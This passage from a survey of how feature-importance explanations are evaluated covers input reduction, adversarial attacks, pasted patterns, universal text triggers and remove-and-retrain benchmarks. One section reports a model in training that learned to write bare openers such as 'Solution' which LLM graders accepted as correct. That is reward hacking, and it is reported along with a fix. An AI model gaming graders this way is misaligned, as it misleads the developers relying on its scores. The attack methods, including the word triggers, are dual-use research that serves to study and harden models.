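The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in the answer was 0.52. Human scores on the fragments rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. Longer fragments are easier to answer whichever words they contain, but on SQuAD people also chose the model's fragments over random cuts of the same length more often than before (62.75%, up from 53.70%). On VQA that preference barely changed, and on neutral SNLI pairs the human score fell slightly.

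The new objective also trains almost directly for longer fragments, so their length is weak evidence that the model reads questions better. In a control experiment, fine-tuning on randomly cut questions improved neither accuracy nor fragment length, so the model needed to train on its own failures.

### The same fragments in other models

Longpre and colleagues tested three explanations for the fragments, and none of the predictions held up well. If overconfidence causes the fragments, models with better-calibrated confidence should need more words. If they come from quirks of one dataset, models trained on other data should not be able to use them. If they are a sign of poor learning, a model trained to be unsure about them should do better on new data.

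The researchers used BERT and XLNet, which learn from large amounts of general text before they train on questions. Earlier work had found such models better calibrated on unfamiliar data. Even so, BERT needed an average of only 2.32 words of a SQuAD question to keep its answer, and XLNet needed 2.65, compared with 2.04 for the older model that Feng and colleagues had used. BERT was more confident about the fragment than about the full question in 85% of cases. Part of that increase comes from the search, which chooses each deletion to keep confidence as high as possible.

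One way to test whether different models keep the same words is to divide the number of words two fragments share by the number that appear in either. "News" and "news cinema" would score 50%. Fragments from models that differed only in their random starting point averaged 57.1%, against 13.8% for random cuts. Across three architectures, scores ranged from 26.0% to 32.1%. BERT models trained on different datasets also agreed more than chance. XLNet models mostly did too, although one of their 30 dataset pairings scored 22.7%, below the random baseline of 26.3%.

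The fragments also work for models that did not produce them. A BERT trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, scored 78.16 on full SQuAD questions, 61.32 on fragments made with the SQuAD model, and 22.78 on random cuts. Across all pairs of datasets, the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between random cuts and full questions. Feng and colleagues had found similar transfer on SNLI, where a second architecture gave the same label to 81.3% of 150 fragments. The pixel subsets of Carter and colleagues transferred far worse, perhaps because a pixel search covers many more combinations.

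Longpre and colleagues take this as evidence against dataset bias, but the datasets could share a bias. All of them guarantee that the answer is in the supplied text, and people who write questions tend to ask about whatever stands out. Given only the fragment "who", several models could therefore choose the same prominent person, which would help them on all of these datasets without requiring much reading skill.

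The paper also reports that 40% of the SQuAD fragments were empty, which would mean that the model often gave the same answer with no question. This is hard to reconcile with the random baseline's score of 26.42. A random cut to zero words is empty too, so the random cuts should have matched the fragments at least 40% of the time and scored around 35.

The third test repeated the 2018 remedy by penalizing models, from the start of their training on questions, for confidence on fragments. As intended, the fragments became easier for people, who answered 43.5% of them exactly right, up from 32.0%. But the models' average F1 fell by 0.2 points on the kind of data they had trained on, by 2.7 points on other datasets, and by 0.6 points on Adversarial SQuAD, which is designed to mislead question-answering models. Results on Adversarial SQuAD varied widely between models. The one trained on SQuAD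 gained 3.1 points, while the one trained on SearchQA lost 4.0.

These results weaken the 2018 diagnosis more than the observation behind it. BERT is still overconfident on nonsense, and good calibration on ordinary text does not guarantee good calibration on fragments. Feng and colleagues had already argued that rescaling all of a model's confidences would not fix its confidence on particular inputs. But it no longer follows that the fragments are noise, or that a model that rejects them is better. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments contain useful signals that people can't interpret. If so, an explanation that flags such words could be faithful even though it looks absurd. Neither study shows, however, that a model relies on the fragment's words when it has the whole question.

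### Language models and stripped text

Unlike the older models, a chatbot can reply that a question makes no sense. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed different classes of words from questions and gave the shortened questions to eight models. GPT-5.4 solved 90.8% of a set of school arithmetic problems when given the full text, and 82.8% without articles, prepositions and other function words. It solved 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers, and 18.9% with only nouns and numbers.

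This result comes from a different kind of test than the 2018 result, which it seems to contradict. The filter deletes the same kinds of word from every text, whereas input reduction searches for deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged. A guided search might still find very short prompts that work. Adeyemi and colleagues also lowered the maximum response length as they cut more words, and counted a response without a recognisable answer as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.6% to 5.5% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get about half right. Most of its responses therefore can't have contained a readable yes or no, and some may have been sensible requests for the missing words.

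Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) came closer to input reduction in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* by shortening a worked example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their search tries large cuts first and then smaller ones, and keeps a cut only if the model still produces the same formulas for two test cases. Across six models, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. What remained was mostly labels and formulas, which make more sense than the single word "did". But a worked example contains far more repetition than a question does, and the study used only one worked example.

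*FrugalPrompt* (2025) keeps only the parts of a prompt with the highest importance scores. Cutting 20% of the prompt preserved performance for most models on four language tasks. This is a much smaller cut than for SQuAD questions, which lost about 80% of their words.

A model can also have legitimate reasons for keeping its answer when part of the input is removed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the options from multiple-choice tests, without the questions. All 12 models did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes tried to guess the missing question. On the science test, 83% of these guesses matched the original question when the model's answer was correct, but only 9% did when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues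 argue that this takes skill. The prompt had also told the models to use any strategy necessary, so the task called for guessing.

In a shallower success, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. Memory can also help. A Qwen2.5 model shown only the first 40% of each problem in a well-known mathematics test still recovered 39.2% of the problems (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). When a model can still answer because it has seen the test before, its success is little evidence of which words matter in a new question.

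Recent work on questions about images removes the image and keeps the text. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models then often describe an image that would justify their answer, and that these descriptions look no different from those of real images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests a remedy much like the one from 2018. Fine-tuning reduced the rate of such answers on blank or wrong images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, depending on the model, but the models also sometimes declined to answer when given the right image.

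### Near-empty answers that graders accept

Developers also use language models to grade responses. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and judges whether the response is correct. Developers can then train another model to produce responses that the grader accepts. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The model had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the grader kept accepting them.

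The researchers then tried ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the graders marked them correct.

| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

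Claude's worst case was a single blank space, which it accepted as a solution to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set. These errors are more clearly mistakes than the answers to SQuAD fragments, because a blank space is never a correct solution, whereas a fragment of a question may still hint at the right answer.

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. A Qwen2.5 7B grader trained on the combined set accepted only 0.1% of the near-empty responses and still agreed closely with human graders. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, however, since a grader built from the same model with only the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1%. The additions mainly helped with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. *Which Loopholes Get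 Found?* (2026) still includes empty symbols and bare openers in its tests of graders.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a kind of removal test on the grader's input, deleting the question and leaving only the response and the reference answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, the share of near-empty responses accepted on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. The question text was therefore helping to produce the false approvals, perhaps because the grader solved the problem itself and compared its solution with the reference. On a set of more general reasoning questions, the share fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must account for most of the errors there.

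## Attacks confined to flagged features and patterns moved to new inputs

A removal test has to replace the features it removes with something. An adversarial attack avoids choosing a replacement because it changes features by degrees. If the features an explanation flags are the ones the classifier relies on, a small change to those features alone should be enough to flip the label, while flipping it by changing only the other features should take a large change.

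Another test moves a whole recognisable pattern, such as a logo or a word, into inputs where it does not belong. This extends the transplant tests of Guo and colleagues, which compared flagged pixels with random ones, to patterns a person can name.

### The smallest change that flips a label

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, turned the confined attack into a measurement. For an input x with the label y, and a set of features S, they define

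ε(S) = the smallest size of δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ is zero outside S.

Here f returns the classifier's label and δ is the list of changes to the features. The size of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing four pixels by 0.5 each gives a size of 1, the same as turning one pixel from black to white. If an explanation is right, ε should be small for the flagged features and large for the rest. The two measurements correspond to the removal test and the keep-only test.

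Computing ε exactly for a large network takes too long, so Hsieh and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They ran it for 100 steps and searched for the smallest change that still worked. If the attack flips the label with a change of size 3, the true minimum is at most 3, but a better attack might flip it with a change of size 2. This matters most when the attacker may change only the unflagged features, because a high score is then supposed to be evidence for the explanation, but a weak attack also produces a high score.

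The researchers tested several explanation methods on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, using 100 random examples from each. They flagged between 5% and 45% of the features, measured ε at each step, and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

| Ranking | Digits, attack on flagged (lower is better) | Digits, attack on rest (higher is better) | Photographs, attack on flagged (lower is better) | Photographs, attack on rest (higher is better) |
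|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 91.97 | 85.98 | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Single deletion | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 176.61 | 78.58 | 158.01 | 21.56 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |

On digits, every method beat the random ranking in both columns. Meaningful perturbation, which learns a mask over the image, barely did so when the attacker could change only the pixels it flagged. On photographs, three methods did worse than random in that test. Attacks on the pixels flagged by meaningful perturbation needed changes nearly three times as large as attacks on random pixels.

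The likely reason is that random pixels are scattered over the whole photograph, so an attacker who controls them can reach every object in it. A mask that covers one compact region confines the attacker to that region, even if it is the right one. The random ranking matches the number of flagged pixels but not their layout, so moving each method's own mask to a random place in the image would be a fairer comparison.

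The plain gradient did surprisingly well. Hsieh and colleagues suggest this is because it needs no reference value for an absent feature, whereas they had set the other methods to treat zero as absent. But the test may favour gradient maps simply because PGD also follows a gradient to choose its changes, so a gradient map largely marks the pixels the attack would use anyway. In a classifier that only adds up weighted features, the pixels with the largest gradients would be the best ones to attack.

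The researchers designed Greedy-AS to score well on these two measurements, so its first place is not evidence that it is more faithful. It builds the flagged set in steps of 5% of the features, estimating what each candidate adds when combined with random selections of the others. The combinations matter, since a simpler version that evaluated each feature separately scored 171.56 when the attacker could change only the pixels it flagged in digit images, not far from the random ranking.

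As a more independent check, Hsieh and colleagues ran removal and keep-only tests with random values as the fill. Greedy-AS came first in five of six comparisons, which included a text task. SHAP did best in the removal test on photographs, but its maps looked noisy, so the researchers suspected that it had found pixels that are vulnerable to attack but meaningless. That objection relies on how plausible the maps look, and it is awkward because the researchers' own measure gives higher scores to explanations that find vulnerable pixels.

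The text task was to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. When the attacker could change only the flagged words, the random ranking scored 7.64 and the explanation methods scored between 2.41 and 4.04, a clear difference. When the attacker could change only the other words, the random ranking scored 1.71 and the methods between 1.74 and 2.13. Holding a few keywords fixed hardly hinders an attacker who controls the rest of the text. The classifier represents each word as 300 numbers, and the attack shifts those numbers, usually to values that match no word, instead of swapping one word for another.

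### Sensitivity and the original label

A successful attack shows that the classifier is sensitive to the features the attacker changed. Those features need not be what produced the label in the first place. Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan whenever

income − 5 × debt

is above 4, with both amounts in units of 10,000 dollars. An applicant with an income of 10 and no debt scores 10 and gets the loan. To reverse the decision, an attacker would have to lower the income by 6 or raise the debt by 1.2. The attack test therefore ranks debt as far more important than income, although debt contributed nothing to this applicant's score. A removal test that sets features to zero gives the opposite ranking. Without the income the applicant is refused, and setting the debt to zero changes nothing because it is zero already.

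Both rankings are valid, because the removal test identifies what raised the score, while the attack test identifies what could most easily have brought it down. The attack test's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in thousands, the necessary change would be 12 instead of 1.2, and income would appear more important. This is less of a problem for images, because pixels all share one scale.

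Hsieh and colleagues want an explanation to include absences such as the missing debt. For a handwritten 1, Greedy-AS flagged black pixels to the left of the stroke, because lighting them would turn the digit into a 4 or a 7. A removal test that blanks these pixels can't reveal their importance, since they are already black. The researchers also tried a version in which the attack had to produce a particular label. For a 7, the flagged pixels were at the upper left when the target was a 9, where a stroke would close the loop, and at the lower right when the target was a 2, where a 2 has its base.

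Black pixels can be a sensible answer to the question "why a 7 and not a 9?", but it is unfair to fail an explanation for omitting them if it is meant only to show which ink led to the label. Single deletion with a black fill can never flag a black pixel, so its lower score on digits is partly due to a narrower definition of importance, not a false claim about the network.

A network trained to play the video game Breakout shows the same difference. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of heat map for it. The gradient map was brightest beside the ball, where the ball would have to be to change the network's predicted score most. The map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output itself among the pixels so that their shares add up to it, was brightest on the ball.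 Members of the team had developed LRP, so they were not neutral, but their distinction holds whichever method one prefers. An attack that moved the ball would have to change the pixels beside it too, but its success would not make those pixels the reason for the network's original move.

An attacker can change a photograph's label by adding evidence for any of 999 other classes, without touching the evidence for the original one. If such evidence is easiest to add in a patch of sky, the attack will single out the sky, even if the network recognised the aeroplane by its wings.

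### Attacks that use importance to choose their targets

Attackers had used importance scores for years before anyone used attacks to evaluate the scores. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted the saliency map to find the pixels to change that would be most effective in getting an image classified as a chosen wrong class. Their map gives a pixel a positive score only if brightening it would raise the output for the target class and lower the combined output for all other classes. The score is the product of the sizes of these two effects.

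Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. In one of the paper's examples, brightening the first pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the other classes by 0.1. Brightening the second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Each pixel fails one condition, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack brightens the best pair, recalculates the map and repeats. On MNIST, it produced the intended wrong label 97.10% of the time, after changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

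The map ranks the pixels that could make the network classify a 0 as a 7. It clearly helped to find effective pixels, but it does not explain the original label, because those pixels may have played no part in the network's recognising the 0. The network's response is also sometimes reasonable. When Papernot and colleagues started from an empty image, the attack produced recognisable digits for 0, 2, 3 and 5.

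TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, comes closer to testing an explanation. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes how it ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output, then replaces them with synonyms in that order until the label changes. For each word, it considers up to 50 candidates and keeps only those that are the same part of speech and, according to a separate model, leave the sentence's meaning nearly the same. In one negative film review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier then classified the review as positive.

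The researchers also ran the attack on randomly chosen words, changing the same share of words and finding synonyms the same way. The table shows how accurate BERT remained.

| Texts | Share of words changed | Accuracy before attack | After attack on ranked words | After attack on random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
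| Sentence pairs | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

The random version is an important control because the attack tries many changes to find one that works, running BERT an average of 166 times for a film review of 20 words. With that many attempts, some labels would flip whichever words it started from, and the last column shows how many did. On film reviews, changing random words lowered BERT's accuracy by 17.7 percentage points, compared with 74.5 for ranked words.

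The result also supports the deletion ranking better than another removal test would, because the ranking came from deleting words but predicted the effect of replacing them. The random baseline may be too easy to beat, though. TextFooler normally skips words such as "the" and "when" during the ranking step, which the researchers removed for the comparison. If the random version changed some of these words, part of the gap comes from skipping them rather than from the ranking.

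Not every changed label was an error, either. People gave the altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, and the altered sentence pairs 85% of the time. Replacing "kid" with "girl", for instance, can mean that a statement no longer follows from the sentence before it. Still, the attacks mostly exploited weaknesses specific to the classifier they targeted. When Jin and colleagues took long film reviews that had fooled one model and gave them to the others, those models classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly.

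For images, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, used an attack to demonstrate the precision of their saliency maps. They start from the view that an attack and a saliency map have the same objective, since both look for the pixels where a small change matters most, which passes over the difference between sensitivity and the original label. Their attack minimises

J(x + p, t) + 50 × (size of p × (1 − M)).

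J measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label t to the altered image, p is the list of changes, and M is the saliency map, with values from 0 to 1. The attacker can change pixels freely where M is 1 and can change other pixels subject to a penalty. The researchers set t to the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. On the ImageNet validation photographs, using the map reduced the size of the change needed to fool a ResNet-50 by an average of 56.5%, with the network's confidence in the wrong label kept at 99.99%.

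The reduction is weaker support for the maps than it appears, because restricting an attacker can't make the smallest successful change any smaller. Any change that works within the flagged region was also open to an unrestricted attacker. The ordinary attack must therefore have been making changes more than twice as large as necessary on average. PGD normally maximises damage within a fixed limit and does nothing to keep changes well below it. The new term penalises large changes over most of the image, so it might have shrunk them with almost any map. The main paper includes no comparison with a shuffled map or a map from another photograph, so the 56.5% reduction can't be credited to the choice of region.

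Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, went further and derived the explanation from the attack itself. Their method, AXAI, attacks the whole image and flags the segments that contain the most strongly altered pixels. They reason that whoever can fool a model "certainly knows what the model may be thinking".

To check this, they took images on which the attack had fooled the model, restored them, and attacked only some of the pixel values. When they attacked the 30% that the first attack had changed most, a ResNet34 classified only 7% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. When they attacked the other 70%, it classified 88% correctly. The test is circular, because it uses one attack to select the values most useful for fooling the model and then a similar attack to confirm that they are useful. The result also reverses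 with a much smaller selection. Attacking the most altered 2% left an accuracy of 80%, while attacking the remaining 98% left 12%.

### A photographer's tag that turns a car into a horse

The best-known pattern that researchers have moved to a new image is a line of text. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier, using PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches in several areas of a picture and passes the summary to a linear SVM. The two classifiers found horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

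For one photograph, the deep network's heat map covered the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag naming the picture's source. The researchers then found similar tags, unnoticed in almost a decade of use, on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection.

They then cut the tag out of the photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse in it. The deep network's response barely changed, so the edit had not simply spoiled the picture. Next they placed an image of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse until they added the tag.

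Unlike the prediction about off-centre digits, hardly anyone would have made this one without the explanation. The tag in the altered image is also realistic, since a photographer who tags pictures of horses could well tag a picture of a car in the same place.

The evidence from the car comes from only one image. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may already have brought the classifier close to "horse", and the tag might have less effect on a car in a garage. Adding the tag to every car photograph in the collection would give a success rate. Putting different text in the same corner would show whether the classifier responds to this tag or to any small print. Moving the tag to the upper right would show whether its position matters. The classifier summarises different areas of the picture separately, so it may have learned to detect the tag only at the bottom.

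To find out how common such habits are, Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps of all the horse images by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. They found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, in upright and in wide photographs. Grouping all the heat maps guards against presenting one odd example as typical. The groups also explain how the classifier could rely on a tag that appears on only a fifth of the horse pictures and still do well on the rest.

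The same analysis revealed a pattern in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heat maps by eye. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the edges of the others by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the edges differently strongly affected its output. Because this changed the suspected pattern and left the aeroplane alone, it was a removal test on something no person would count as part of the object.

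### Pasted objects and trigger words

The tag came from a heat map of the input, but other researchers have taken their patterns from inside the network. The *Activation Atlas* (2019), by researchers at Google and OpenAI, displays pictures of what combinations of a network's internal units respond to. Some pictures associated with great white sharks contained what looked like baseball stitching. When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the photograph a great white shark.

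Stephen Casper and colleagues made this procedure more systematic in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021). They used an image generator to produce patches that push a network towards a chosen class, studied the patches to guess which real objects the network associated with that class, and then pasted in photographs of those objects. The last step is a proper test of the guess because a generated patch might work through some detail that people can't see, while an ordinary photograph that nobody has optimised to fool the network would contain such a detail only by chance.

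These tests are weak evidence when researchers choose which examples to show. Suppose pasting an arbitrary object into a picture of a whale changes the model's label to shark in 1% of cases. A researcher who tries 200 objects then has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), even if the pictures that suggested the objects are worthless. Researchers who present a successful collage should therefore report how many objects they tried and how often the successful one works on other whales. They should also test randomly chosen objects at the same size and in the same position, because a large object may change the label simply by covering part of the whale.

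Trying one pattern on many inputs is easier with text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), by Eric Wallace, Shi Feng and colleagues, used gradients to search for words that change a model's answer whatever text they are added to. On the SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other, single words such as "nobody" reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Because accuracy was measured over thousands of pairs, a few lucky examples are unlikely to explain the drop, although the search could choose from a whole vocabulary.

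Such a word is better evidence of how the classifier behaves than of whether any explanation is right, because the search was for anything that would change the label and did not start from a claim about what matters in ordinary sentences. Adding "nobody" would test an explanation only if the explanation had already flagged the word as a sign of contradiction, as the word lists of Guo and colleagues had flagged "edu" for Macintosh posts. The model may also not be entirely wrong, since a person might read "nobody a man is sleeping" as a denial even though it is ungrammatical.

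Confined attacks give researchers less opportunity to be selective than pasted patterns do, because the explanation fixes the region in advance and a program treats every input the same way. Their changes are more artificial, however. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* objects that nobody can guarantee inputs altered in this way still resemble the data the model learned from. Even a small change can have this problem, since an attacked photograph can look identical to the original and still contain a faint pattern that no camera would produce. A pasted baseball is obvious, and whales rarely appear with baseballs, but the baseball itself looks like something the network has seen. The photographer's tag is the most realistic because it was already in the data.

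### Flagged pixels blended into other photographs

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, combined the two designs for a different purpose, which was to change an image's explanation without changing its label. For each image, their program finds the classifier's second most likely class and takes a photograph that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. It then runs an explanation method on this photograph and blends the flagged pixels faintly into the first image, in the same positions. A picture of a dog might receive a trace of the most important pixels from a picture of a cat.

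If the flagged pixels carry the evidence for "cat", blending even a faint copy of them into another image should change the classifier's confidence more than a meaningless change would. The researchers used images from 500 ImageNet classes, with three source photographs for each image, and compared the results with random noise. The table shows the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, when the source photograph had a weight of 15% in the blended pixels. The second column gives the share of positively scored features that the program blended in. Confidence changes are in percentage points.

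| Classifier | Share blended | Confidence change, flagged pixels | Confidence change, noise | Explanation change, flagged pixels | Explanation change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 2.16 | 0.97 | 30.9% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 6.51 | 2.68 | 76.6% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 16.76 | 6.92 | 110.6% | 96.4% |
| Vision transformer | 1% | 1.97 | 0.41 | 78.7% | 47.2% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 6.12 | 1.25 | 153.7% | 94.5% |
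| Vision transformer | 80% | 12.97 | 2.74 | 188.8% | 122.0% |

The flagged pixels changed the confidence in the original label more than twice as much as noise did in the ResNet, and nearly five times as much in the transformer. This mildly supports the explanations, but noise is the wrong comparison because any piece of a real photograph might affect a classifier more than noise does. The researchers should also have blended in unflagged pixels from the same source. They recorded only the change in confidence in the original label, so their results don't show whether confidence in "cat" rose, as the explanation predicts, or whether the cat's pixels merely disturbed the picture and raised confidence in some third class.

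Pesce and colleagues were more interested in the last two columns. The change in the explanation is the sum of the differences between the old and new maps, divided by the total of the old one. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%, so the transformer's map kept little of the original after the largest injection. The researchers conclude that such explanations are dangerously fragile. In the ResNet, though, their method changed the map hardly more than noise did, and slightly less than noise with 1% of the features.

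A map that changes while the label stays the same may still be accurate. The classifier may be using different evidence for "dog" in the altered picture, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Or it may be using the same pixels as before, in which case at least one of the two maps is wrong. The confidence figures can't distinguish these cases. Removing the pixels flagged by each map, in separate copies of the altered picture, would show which map better predicts the classifier's behavior on that picture.

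## How the result depends on what fills the rest of the input

Blanking the flagged pixels of an image removes the evidence in them, but it also leaves holes unlike anything in the training data. If the label then changes, either effect could be the reason, because classifiers often respond unpredictably to off-distribution inputs. The same uncertainty affects any test that must replace the features it removes.

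### Retraining on images with holes

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The first network therefore failed mainly because the altered photographs differed from those it was trained on, as in the similar comparison by Carter and colleagues.

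ROAR (remove and retrain), a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, adds retraining to the removal test. It computes an explanation for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. It then trains five networks from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-ranked pixels were the important ones, these networks should do badly.

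Three common methods seemed to work without retraining: plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network). When Hooker and colleagues retrained the network, all three did worse than a random ranking on three collections of photographs, whatever share of the pixels was removed. The three methods also did no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than a random ranking.

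Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of ROAR, which is that the explanations describe the original network but the test measures new ones. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also used artificial data to compare testing with and without retraining. They generated 16 features that shared a random disturbance much larger than the signal about the label, which only four of them contained. They then removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues concluded that testing without retraining had made a bad ranking look good.

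But the original model probably did rely on the uninformative features, because they helped it cancel the disturbance. A version with three features shows how:

A = n + 2s

B = n + s

C = n

Here s is the signal, whose sign is the label, and n is the disturbance. If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model computes A − C, which leaves 2s. When s is 1 and n is −5, A is −3 and C is −5, so the model gets 2 and correctly answers "positive". Setting C to zero changes the result to −3, so the model wrongly answers "negative". A model retrained without C can compute A − B instead and answer correctly.

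The original model therefore relied on C, even though C alone carries no information about the label. An explanation that flags C is faithful, but ROAR would score it poorly because the data contain a substitute for C. ROAR is better suited to identifying which features can predict a dataset's labels than which features a particular classifier uses.

### How the shape of the holes gives the label away

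Retraining also introduces an error. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate it with a task in which a network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object as important, so ROAR deletes it. The retrained network learns to answer "left" when the hole is on the left. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

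They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

C is the class, M is the map of deleted pixels, and x′ is the altered image. The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the holes. The third offsets the second to the extent that the holes are hard to locate in the altered image. In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. The first term is 0 because the remaining pixels add nothing once the map is known, and the second is 1 because the map identifies the class. If every hole has the same conspicuous colour, the third is 0 because the map can be read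 from the image. The total is one bit, which is enough for a network to classify every image correctly without seeing the object.

The leak can be almost as large in real data. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on black-and-white maps showing which pixels had been deleted from CIFAR-10 images. With maps from one explanation method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The same problem makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which Carter and colleagues retrained networks on 5% of the pixels. It may also help explain why ROAR rated common methods below random, since the positions of randomly deleted pixels contain no information about the class.

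To make the missing pixels harder to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

To test the remedy, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A method that does well on one test should usually do well on the other. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed colour as the fill and 0.61 with the neighbour fill. Retraining also mattered much less, as rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 in one removal order and 0.94 in the other, up from 0.15 and 0.09. They therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time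 to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. They call the resulting procedure ROAD (remove and debias).

Two versions of a test can agree and both be wrong, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. This may be partly because adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 are highly correlated (0.89). Filling in an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours largely restores it, so removing the scattered pixels flagged by a map takes away little information, however important those pixels are. Removing a whole patch flagged by a smooth map takes away much more. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also finds that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on the fill.

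### What the response to an unfamiliar fill depends on

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the usual objection. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop in confidence. Training on the fill might have changed the response, but it would also have produced a different model.

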